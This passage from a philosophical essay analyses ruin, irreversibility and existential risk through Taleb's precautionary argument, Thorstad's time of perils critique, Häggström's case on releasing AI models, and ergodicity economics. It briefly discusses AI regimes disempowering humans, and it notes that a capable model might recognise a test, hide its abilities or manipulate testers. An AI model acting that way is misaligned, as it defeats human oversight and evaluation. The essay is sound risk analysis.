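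Even if an AI regime fell, humans would not necessarily recover their influence. Another group of AI systems might replace it, or the systems' stored values might become corrupted and lead them to pursue something else. The world would still be in the same absorbing set, so disempowerment could last much longer than any particular regime. Humans would regain power only by taking it back or being given it, and a regime able to guard its values for a million years could probably stop them from taking it.

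### A species and a person

The loss of a species is usually permanent, but there may be a recovery path if someone has kept its cells. In 2003, researchers used frozen cells to clone the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid died within minutes of birth. A beetle species that died out before anyone collected it has no recovery path, because no technology can copy a genome that no longer exists anywhere. Another beetle might evolve to fill the same role in the forest, which would restore the ecosystem without bringing back the species.

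Death is an absorbing state for the person who dies. Christov-Moore and colleagues call any agent that faces such a state "mortal". The best argument against treating death as a fixed boundary is that medicine has moved it. A stopped heart once meant death, but doctors now often restart it. In some organ donations, doctors declare death a few minutes after circulation stops, because it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. The patient's state therefore depends partly on what other people have decided to do. The case for permanence is much stronger once the brain has decayed, because there is nothing left to revive.

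### The problem of evidence

Nobody can observe that a state will last forever. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. They recommend reporting the failure to recover by that date separately from any claim of permanence.

A dictatorship's long survival does not show that it is permanent. Suppose one has lasted 300 years. If it had a constant 1% chance of falling each year, it would still have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so its survival is just about compatible with an average wait of only 100 years before it falls. To conclude from the record alone that the yearly chance was below one in a million, people would need to watch it survive for about three million years.

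People can also make the opposite mistake and expect a recovery that is no longer possible. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows. Everyone else expects to overthrow it within their lifetimes, which is reasonable given the evidence they have.

Suppose that proof of the lock-in leaks out. Greaves wants to count the takeover as the catastrophe, since the leak merely revealed it. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't make this distinction. A permanent dictatorship is much more likely given the leak, so the expected value of the future falls sharply, as if the leak had done the damage. Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging to assess what the leak would *cause*. This moves the probability of each world without a leak to the worlds that would have resulted from one. If people could have overthrown the regime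 before the leak, they still can afterwards, though they now have misleading evidence that they cannot.

A claim that an outcome is permanent therefore needs a model of why each route back is closed. For human extinction, the model is short, because nobody would be left to act. For a dictatorship, it has to cover rebellion, technical failure, a split among the rulers and a ruler's change of mind, and the analyst may have overlooked a route. Suppose that a regime has a one in a million chance of ever falling according to a model, and analysts are 95% sure that the model is right. If it is wrong, they put the chance at 50%. Their overall probability that the regime will fall is then about 2.5%, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong.

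Believing that an outcome is permanent can also help make it permanent. If everyone in a dictatorship is convinced that resistance is hopeless, nobody resists, even when resistance could have worked. This is a reason to demand a detailed argument that each route to recovery is closed once a disaster has happened. Before it happens, a substantial chance that it would be permanent may be reason enough to avoid the risk.

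Estimates of how often societies recover can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a policy may prevent mostly recoverable catastrophes. For example, if a policy cuts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 8% to 1% and the chance of a permanent one from 2% to 1%, the share of catastrophes that are permanent rises from a fifth to a half, even though the risk of permanent loss has halved.

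### Whose ruin counts

Burning the only copy of a manuscript is as permanent as human extinction, in that nobody will ever read it again. Much smaller events also leave permanent traces. Tarsney notes that shining a laser pointer at the sky will affect which photons cross a distant region of space a billion years from now. If every such difference counts, almost every action leads to an absorbing state, and the triviality objection applies again. As with the filled-in pond, the answer depends on which system we choose to test.

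Bostrom's definition makes that choice through the scope and severity of the harm. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that the harm has to affect all future generations and be "terminal", a word Bostrom also applies to disasters with survivors. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that he counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to as part of humanity. Humanity's potential, in his definition, is the ability to create or protect whatever turns out to be valuable, including the welfare of other beings. Both definitions exclude the manuscript and the beetle, but they do so by specifying what is important.

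We could rely less on particular values by limiting the test to losses that end the ability to recover from losses, as losing the last coin does for a gambler. After the manuscript burns, its author can write another. After the beetle dies out, people can protect other species, and after one person dies, others can carry on that person's work. After human extinction, no human can do any of these things. This explains why human extinction differs from the other cases without claiming that people are worth more than beetles.

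I think this is the best available principle, but it still depends on a value judgement. A beetle species also loses every capacity it had when it dies out, so anyone who uses the principle has to explain why human capacities matter more. One answer is that humans can deliberately correct a much wider range of mistakes, including some that harm beetles, but that is a good reason only for someone who cares about those corrections. Greaves mentions philosophers who think humans do so much harm to other animals that early extinction would be better overall. They can accept every probability in the model and still deny that extinction is ruin.

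Disempowerment makes it harder to avoid deciding who should be able to correct mistakes, and towards what ends. An AI civilisation that took power from humans might be excellent at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If all that matters is that somebody can correct mistakes, nothing has been lost. To count the takeover as ruin, a defender of the test has to add that *humans* should be able to correct them, or that the AI civilisation would correct them towards the wrong ends. Either premise may well be right, but neither follows from humans being unable to regain power.

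## The ruin argument, premise by premise

The best-known argument for treating ruin differently from other harms comes from the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a rule about actions that might severely harm public health or the global environment. Nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and the people who propose it have to supply the evidence. The argument for this rule has four steps:

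1. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually suffer it, with probability 1.
2. Ruin lasts for ever, so the harm it does is infinite.
3. The benefits of taking a risk are finite, so they can never offset a chance of ruin, however small.
4. Society must therefore avoid any action that could lead to systemic ruin, whatever the cost.

Harm is systemic if it spreads through a whole system, as a pandemic does, and local if it stays where it started. Taleb and colleagues use "ruin" in a wider sense, for any unrecoverable loss, including the extinction of one species. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and which most people in the United States eat. They don't apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local.

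Steps 1 and 2 give separate reasons to avoid small risks. If ruin is infinitely bad, even a single exposure is intolerable, whether or not it is repeated. Much of the case against small risks depends on how they add up over repeated exposures if ruin is very bad but not infinitely bad.

Taleb and colleagues treat precaution as decisive only where ruin is at stake. Elsewhere it still matters but can be weighed against other considerations. For example, there was a case for caution about cigarettes long before anyone had proved them harmful. This position is weaker than the strong absorbing-state test, so someone could accept all four steps and still think that a threat to a river calls for special caution.

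### Does repetition make ruin certain?

Taleb and colleagues give the example of a risk of one in ten thousand. If the hazard h is the same at every exposure, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin reaches 50% after 6,931 exposures, or 19 years at one exposure a day, and 99% after about 46,000. The chance of survival approaches zero for any constant h above zero, however small, which proves the first step of the argument for a constant hazard.

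But hazards can change. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each period. If every hazard is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. An infinite sum makes ruin certain because the chance of surviving a period with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h). The chance of surviving n periods is therefore at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the first n hazards, and this goes to zero if s grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some period onwards add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all those periods is better than even. The earlier periods are finite in number and each leaves some chance of survival, so the overall chance is positive.

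| Hazard in successive periods | Sum of the hazards | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 every time | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.645 | 0.5 |
| 1%, 0.9%, 0.81%, … | 0.1 | 0.905 |

The third row has hazards of 1/n², starting from n = 2. Since 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², most of the factors in the product cancel, and the chance of surviving up to period N is (N + 1)/2N, which approaches one half. The first of these hazards is 2,500 times the constant hazard in the top row, yet the constant hazard makes ruin certain and these do not. The second row shows that hazards shrinking towards zero can still make ruin certain if they shrink too slowly.

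A gambler's hazard can fall simply because the gambler gets richer. Suppose a gambler has ten units, bets one unit at a time at even money and wins 55% of the bets. Let r be the probability of ever being one unit down. The gambler either loses the first bet or wins it and later falls by two units, so

r = 0.45 + 0.55r²

The solutions are 1 and 9/11. The smaller one applies because the odds are favourable and the gambler's fortune tends to grow. For a gambler with ten units to go broke, the fortune has to fall one unit below its previous low ten times, each with probability 9/11, so the probability of ruin is (9/11)¹⁰, or about 13%. With twenty units it is under 2%. Most of the danger comes early, while the fortune is small. Favourable odds don't help a gambler who stakes everything on each bet, because the first loss ruins them. Choosing the size of the stakes raises questions about growth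 rates and logarithmic utility, which belong to ergodicity economics.

The constant-hazard calculation also assumes that we learn nothing about the next exposure from surviving one. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), describes a case where survival would be informative. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project were unsure whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, though their report recommended further work. The test went ahead in July 1945.

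Suppose the physicists had put the chance of ignition at 1 in 10,000. That number would have measured their uncertainty about a physical fact. Either explosions of that kind ignite the atmosphere or they don't, so after one test without ignition, a second of the same size would have added almost no risk. The total risk from 6,931 identical tests would still have been about 1 in 10,000. Those tests would not have settled whether a larger bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

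Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This doesn't follow even for a constant hazard, because a single exposure at 1 in 10,000 has only that chance of causing ruin, and a hundred have about a 1% chance. Their best reason is that anyone who finds one such risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too, and so will never stop. That is a good objection to taking risks on the same terms day after day, but it is much weaker against a risk that people need to take only once, or a series with a definite end.

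### Will humanity's risk fall?

Whether repeated risks make human ruin certain therefore depends on how the hazard changes over time. The online essay *What is existential security* collects what Toby Ord wrote about this in his book *The Precipice*. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it fell by a tenth each century, as in the last row of the table, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord suggests that such a decline may not require ever-growing effort, because institutions built now could reduce the risk in many later centuries, and because humanity might run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

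The essay adds that the annual risk need not keep falling if it is low enough and the future is finite. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%. No actual series of exposures has to go on for ever, so in practice the size of the sum of the risks matters more than whether it is infinite.

The idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level is the time of perils hypothesis. Its best-known critic is the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

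v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only four times the value of one century, while at 0.1% it is 999 times. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as much risk as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is worth only a tenth as much, counting from the start of this century.

This is a difficulty for the ruin argument, because the more certain it is that repetition will eventually bring ruin, the less people gain by preventing ruin today. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

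The result changes if the risk falls over time. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safer period.

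In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that estimates of cumulative risk can hide this problem. Nick Bostrom had calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. His example spreads those lives over a billion years. If the risk is constant, even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in every century's risk, and people today have little control over distant centuries.

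Thorstad also points out that people who escape one catastrophe may die in another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on preventing biological disasters. In one version of their model, it was between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad reworks the estimate, assuming a total extinction risk of 20% per century and counting only a reduction in this century's biological risk, and the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. These criticisms are convincing if risk stays high, but a brief time of perils would weaken them considerably.

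Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good enough reason to expect risk to fall by the required amount. One suggestion is that humanity will become wiser, but its proponents say little about how this would reduce risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed economic argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more on safety. On this argument, risk may rise before it falls. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that work on safety can itself be dangerous. For instance, technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Countries also may not allocate resources well, since each would prefer the others to pay for everyone's safety.

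Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer part of this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the economic argument. In their model, the hazard rises directly with technology, but good policy can still bring it down fast enough for long-term survival to be possible. They think the model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. It still relies on a planner who can trade consumption for safety across the whole economy, which is a lot to assume about a world of competing states.

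Other replies to Thorstad question the assumption that the hazard is constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another online essay, discusses the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The essay treats this as much too pessimistic. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur for as long as people are exposed to them, but others may arise only during a transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears and pose much less danger afterwards, or it might turn out to be impossible.

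Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the long-run chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks that the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost zero at the higher risk and 37% at the lower, so the overall chance is about 18%. Using the average of the two risks would give only 0.4%. Similarly, anyone who gives a 5% probability to humanity becoming permanently safe must put its chance of surviving for ever at 5% or so, however bleak the other possibilities are.

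The dispute is mainly about how much probability to assign to permanent safety. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that such a probability needs evidence. Anyone can invent scenarios with high stakes, such as a future in which captors force everybody to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them deserve almost no probability. In the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis, risk is very high today, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more.

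Yetter-Chappell answers that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols, which seems right. In an earlier online exchange, Thorstad granted that, on many assumptions, a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils would give reducing existential risk astronomical value. Neither has shown what the probability is. But the claim that ruin is certain is much stronger than the claim that risk will probably stay high, and defending it requires being sure that the hazards never fall fast enough to leave some chance of survival.

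### Is ruin infinitely bad?

The second step has a similar problem with time, because the claim that ruin is certain weakens the claim that it is infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and they conclude that the total is infinite because ruin lasts for ever. But extinction deprives people only of the future they would otherwise have had. If they would otherwise face a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year, that future would last 9,999 years on average. Its loss is then finite, unless the value of each year grows fast enough to outpace the risk.

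Treating permanent effects as infinite also covers too many cases. If burning the only copy of a manuscript leaves every later year slightly worse, and the years never end, the total harm is infinite. By the same method, the eradication of smallpox would have infinite value, because it may prevent deaths in every future century. Taleb and colleagues describe potential gains as necessarily finite, but give no reason to count duration only for losses.

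Suppose ruin is nonetheless infinitely bad. Then an action with a 0.1% chance of ruin and one with a 10% chance both have infinite expected harm, so expected harm cannot rank them, even though the first is clearly better. Inaction also carries some chance of ruin. For example, if a government declines to develop a vaccine, the disease might have a tiny chance of ending civilisation. If every option has infinite expected harm, the triviality objection returns.

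There are three ways to repair this.

If ruin is a very large but finite loss, a 10% chance of it is a hundred times as bad as a 0.1% chance, as it should be. But benefits can then offset risks again. If ruin is a billion times as bad as a guaranteed benefit is good, that benefit justifies any chance of ruin below one in a billion. People must also agree on the size of the loss. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future people instead raises the figure to ten billion.

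Economists already use this method for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares possible futures by the welfare they would bring, concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety. This conclusion falls far short of a ban on every action with some chance of catastrophe.

**Minimising the chance of ruin before all else** means comparing options by their chance of ruin and considering anything else only to break a tie. This ranks a 0.1% chance of ruin above a 10% chance without requiring a measure of how bad ruin is. But exact ties almost never happen, so other values would hardly ever count. If one policy saved ten million lives and another saved nobody but had a chance of ruin lower by one in a trillion, anyone following the rule would have to choose the second. The rule also needs a time limit, because if ruin is certain in the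 long run under every policy, all policies tie and the rule gives no guidance about delaying it.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold prevents paralysis, since people can disregard the minute risks of ordinary life. Thorstad's blog post lists several proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The range shows how arbitrary the choice is. Borel's figure is roughly a cyclist's risk of dying over 35 miles, according to a passage Thorstad quotes from Greaves and William MacAskill, yet it is sensible to wear a helmet against a risk of that size.

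A threshold also lets small risks accumulate, which the first step warns against. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million could accept ten million independent exposures at nine in ten million each, and ruin would be 99.99% likely. Applying the threshold to a whole series of decisions would avoid this, but then somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among them. Above the threshold, a 0.1% and a 10% chance of ruin still count as equally bad if the loss is infinite, so this repair has to be combined with one of the others.

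Treating ruin as a very large finite loss seems the best of the three options. It explains why people should refuse most gambles with extinction, and why a smaller chance of extinction is better than a larger one. A defender of the weak absorbing-state test can also use it to work out how improbable ruin must be before a particular benefit can justify the risk, but can't use it to support the phrase "whatever the cost".

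### The authors' replies

Taleb and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule would lead to paralysis, since even crossing the road is risky. They reply that their argument covers only systemic harm. A pedestrian's death doesn't cause other people to die in the same way, and others may even learn from it. Most progress has come through local failures of this kind, so the rule leaves plenty of room for experiment.

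This greatly reduces the number of actions the rule covers, but everyday actions still have some chance of causing systemic ruin. Häggström suggests that crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Taleb and colleagues answer a similar worry, that scratching one's nose could end life on Earth, by pointing out that small disturbances affect large systems only under special conditions. That makes the probability extremely small, but any positive probability multiplied by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm.

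So they need their other reply, that some risks are practically zero. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for over three billion years. At one trillion a day, that is about 10²⁴ variations. If the variations were independent, this record would suggest that each had a chance of ruin below roughly three in a trillion trillion. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. It is also a poor guide to the risks of new technologies. Still, it is reasonable to ignore risks that are practically zero when crossing the road.

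But ignoring them means using a threshold. Taleb and colleagues seem to use one when they say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying. If ruin were infinitely bad, both probabilities would be unacceptable. If they give up the claim that any chance of ruin outweighs every benefit, their replies are enough to keep the rule from forbidding everyday activities.

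The replies don't help much when every option carries a systemic risk too large to ignore. In such cases, Taleb and colleagues generally favour inaction or removing whatever causes the danger, because new interventions can have unexpected effects. They allow barriers that stop harm from spreading and interventions that have passed careful study. This is sensible advice about fragile systems, but it is a judgement about which risks are larger. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't support that judgement, because both sides of the comparison would then be infinite.

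Inaction is especially risky if the present state of the world is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if technology stopped advancing while the hazard was still positive, the hazard would stay constant and catastrophe would eventually be certain. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. They acknowledge that the danger might instead come from making each new discovery rather than from living with it afterwards. Stopping could then lower the total risk, because people would never run the later experiments. Genetically modified crops and advanced AI could each involve both kinds of risk, so the argument from repetition doesn't by itself favour stopping or continuing.

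### Häggström on releasing AI models

Häggström applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies without claiming that ruin is infinitely bad. In a paper dated 6 August 2025, he asks whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should release GPT-5, which came out that month. He compares the decision to one you might face in a taxi when a bridge has started to rise and the driver offers to jump the gap. You would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing you and your family.

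Häggström says the comparison is imperfect. A new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts eight billion people at risk instead of four, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk. The taxi driver also asks the passengers for their consent, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström doesn't think each person should have a veto, since that would stop any project that affects many people, but he thinks the companies need some democratic form of consent.

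He accepts that some risks are small enough to take. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation would be no reason to withhold it. At one in a million, the expected 8,000 deaths deserve serious weight, but he doesn't treat them as decisive because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses is so controversial. He also leaves future generations out of his main argument, since the deaths of everyone now alive are bad enough and easier to agree about.

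The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He accepts that risk because humanity faces other threats to its survival, which AI might help it avoid. He is comparing one chance of ruin with another, and this comparison would be impossible if ruin counted as infinite harm. Häggström doesn't state his own figure, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which in his personal judgement is in double-digit percentages. He argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, which puts the burden of proof where Taleb and colleagues do.

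Repetition matters because Aaronson's 2% applies to AI development as a whole. If Altman accepted a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could accept another 2% for GPT-6 by the same reasoning, and so could every other company for each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total below 2%, a company would have to hold the risk of each release to a small fraction of that.

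The risks of successive releases are probably not independent, since the models have much in common. If one model turns out to be harmless, that is some evidence that a similar one will be too. But developers keep making their models more capable, so evidence from an earlier model may not apply to a later one.

Companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström thinks these tests can't provide the assurance he wants. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A model that is very good at manipulating people could also put the testers at risk. He thinks the tests have seemed to work mainly because no model so far has been capable enough to cause a society-wide disaster.

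## Non-ergodicity and ergodicity economics

The other argument for treating ruin as a special kind of loss comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters that contrasts the average result of many gamblers with what one gambler experiences over time. An online essay, *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, applies this contrast to humanity's future. It treats games that can end in ruin as a special case of non-ergodicity and concludes that expected values misrepresent them. But a process can be non-ergodic without any risk of ruin, and even certain ruin can be compatible with ergodicity in one standard sense.

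### Two senses of "ergodic"

Peters uses "ergodic" to mean that two averages are equal: the ensemble average, taken over many parallel copies of a process at one time, and the time average, taken along one copy over a long time. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over time converges to that value with probability 1. Fair coin tosses are a simple example. One person who tosses a coin a thousand times should get about 500 heads, and a thousand people who toss once each should also get about 500 between them.

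In Markov chain theory, "ergodic" describes the chain itself. A chain is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other state and doesn't return to its states on a fixed cycle, as a chain that alternates between two states does. A chain with an absorbing state and at least one other state is therefore never ergodic.

Baumann and colleagues connect the two senses in their work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If a chain with finitely many states is ergodic, and its starting state is drawn at random according to the chain's long-run proportions, the two averages of its rewards agree from the first step. With any other start, they may differ at first but agree in the long run. Baumann and colleagues call this weaker property asymptotic ergodicity. They prove that a chain has it if the chain has no fixed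 cycle and always ends up in the same closed class, even if there is no route between some pairs of states.

### A good average and a bad future

The standard example in ergodicity economics is a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. A player who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one round, an average of $105, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

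In a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often. One of each multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% every two rounds. Since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, the player loses about 5.1% a round in the long run.

After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. Only 14% of players are ahead, and the average is high because a few of them were lucky enough to make enormous fortunes. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead, yet expected wealth is still growing by 5% a round.

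The game has no absorbing state, because tails always leaves the player with 60% of what they had, so their wealth never reaches zero. Someone with 52 cents could get back to $100 by throwing thirteen heads in a row. The chance of ever getting back shrinks as the player gets poorer, but it never reaches zero. If the house refused bets below one cent, the game would have an absorbing state, but the two averages differ even without that rule.

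A smaller stake turns the same coin into a good bet. If the player stakes a fraction F of their wealth in each round, one head and one tail together multiply it by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

This is largest when F is a quarter, where it equals 1.0125, which means growth of about 0.6% a round. At a half, the player's wealth neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, and above a half it shrinks. Choosing the stake that maximises long-run growth is known as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. Staking everything, by contrast, always maximises expected wealth.

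In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a standard learning algorithm to choose its stakes in this game. They then ran the trained algorithm 100 times, each for 1,000 rounds and starting with 100 units. The median result was 0.00025 units and the mean was 115. When they trained it on changes in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. The original version had the higher mean, about 48,000, when they ran it a million times, because that many runs included some of the rare ones that made a fortune.

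Researchers have since tried other ways to train systems for long-run growth, including an objective that combines growth and expected reward in adjustable proportions. Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that these methods have so far worked only in fairly simple simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft in a video game.

### Certain ruin in an ergodic process

The delivery robot that can take a short cut through a crowd is the opposite case. It earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for each time step. The short cut takes ten steps and earns 90 points if the trip succeeds, but it carries a 1% risk of destruction. The safe route takes twenty steps and earns 80 points.

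If the robot always takes the short cut, someone eventually destroys it and it earns nothing from then on, so its average reward over an endless series of trips is zero. In a huge fleet of such robots, nearly all are gone by a late enough trip, so the average reward across the fleet on that trip is also close to zero. The two averages agree in the long run, so the process is asymptotically ergodic by Baumann and colleagues' own theorem, even though ruin is certain.

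They nevertheless list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, which is correct in the stricter senses of the word. The robot cannot return from destruction, and the fleet's average on the first trip is 89.1 points, far from zero.

Ruin and non-ergodicity occur together when a process can end in either of two absorbing states, one good and one bad. In the four-state model, a functioning world has a 64.6% chance of ending up secure and a 35.4% chance of ending up ruined. If each secure decade is worth 1 and each ruined decade 0, the long-run average is 0.646 across many such worlds, but either 1 or 0 for any single world.

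| Process | Can it end in ruin? | Do the two averages agree in the long run? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss with everything at stake | No | No |
| Robot that always takes the short cut | Yes | Yes |
| World that ends up secure or ruined | Yes | No |
| Robot that always takes the safe route | No | Yes |

Showing that a process is non-ergodic therefore doesn't show that anything in it is irreversible by the absorbing-state test. A defender of the test can also explain what is wrong with the shortcut without appealing to non-ergodicity.

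### What expected value already includes

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to show that averages can mislead. On a single trip, the short cut earns 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on average, which beats the safe route's 80. But the robot makes its second trip only if it survives the first, so the expected reward from trip k is 90 × 0.99ᵏ. Over n trips, the short cut has an expected total of

8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

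and the safe route earns 80n. After 22 trips, the short cut is still ahead, by 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 trips, the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839, and it stays ahead from then on. However long the robot operates, the short cut's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on trip 112.

This comparison counts trips, and the short cut takes half as long. A robot that used the saved time to make more deliveries would do better on the short cut until about time step 1,900, when a robot on the safe route would have made 95 trips. Either way, the expected total over a long enough working life is higher on the safe route. It is a mistake to multiply the average for one trip by the number of trips, because that assumes a destroyed robot can keep delivering parcels. The standard goal in reinforcement learning is the expected *sum* of rewards, which already accounts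 for the robot's destruction.

Adding up the whole path doesn't solve the problem in the coin toss, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth over any number of rounds. The longtermism essay discusses a harsher version that the economist Tyler Cowen put to the philosopher William MacAskill. Pressing a button has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world, and the offer is made 200 times. If someone presses every time, the world has about seven chances in ten billion of surviving. In the essay's simulation of 500 worlds, the last surviving world ended in round 59. Yet expected happiness after 200 presses is 1.8²⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹, times its present level.

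The robot and the button both carry a constant risk of ruin. Expected value favours caution for the robot because the reward for each delivery stays the same while its chance of survival falls. It favours pressing the button again because each press doubles the prize and reduces the chance of survival by only a tenth. Whether expected value conflicts with survival therefore depends on how fast the prize grows, as well as on whether there is an absorbing state.

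### Growth as the goal

Peters and Gell-Mann propose that a rational person should maximise the time-average growth of their wealth. They argue that an ensemble average matters to a large group that shares its resources, but that an individual can't draw on winnings from outcomes that didn't happen.

For the coin toss, the long-run growth rate is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. Each round adds either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 to the logarithm of the player's wealth. By the law of large numbers, the average change per round converges to its expected value:

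½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053

Maximising long-run growth in such a game is therefore the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738 as a measure of what money is worth to people, arguing that an extra coin means less to someone rich. His idea became part of expected utility theory, in which a utility function assigns a value to each outcome and people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Bernoulli used the logarithm to describe psychology, whereas Peters derives it from the way wealth grows.

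The derivation gives a different answer when gains and losses are fixed sums. A player who wins $50 or loses $40 on each toss, whatever their wealth, and who can go into debt, gains an average of $5 a round in the long run. Maximising growth then means maximising expected wealth, with no special aversion to risk.

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou extend this to other kinds of growth. They look for an increasing function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, then maximise the expected change in that function. In the continuous processes they study, the function's slope at each level of wealth is inversely proportional to the size of the random fluctuations at that level. If the fluctuations are proportional to wealth, the function is the logarithm.

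If the fluctuations shrink as people get richer, the function curves the other way. Poor people then have a good reason to gamble, because those who become rich are likely to stay rich. Peters and Adamou would explain this gambling by poor people's circumstances, whereas an economist might attribute it to a taste for risk. The method doesn't cover every process, because a suitable function exists only if the average drift in wealth is related to the fluctuations in a particular way.

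### A growth rate of minus infinity

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a gamble has any chance of leaving the player with nothing, its expected logarithm is minus infinity too, however good the other outcomes are. Peters and Gell-Mann consider this a strength. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, a bankrupt player has nothing to multiply, so zero is an absorbing state and the infinite penalty reflects the fact that the player cannot recover.

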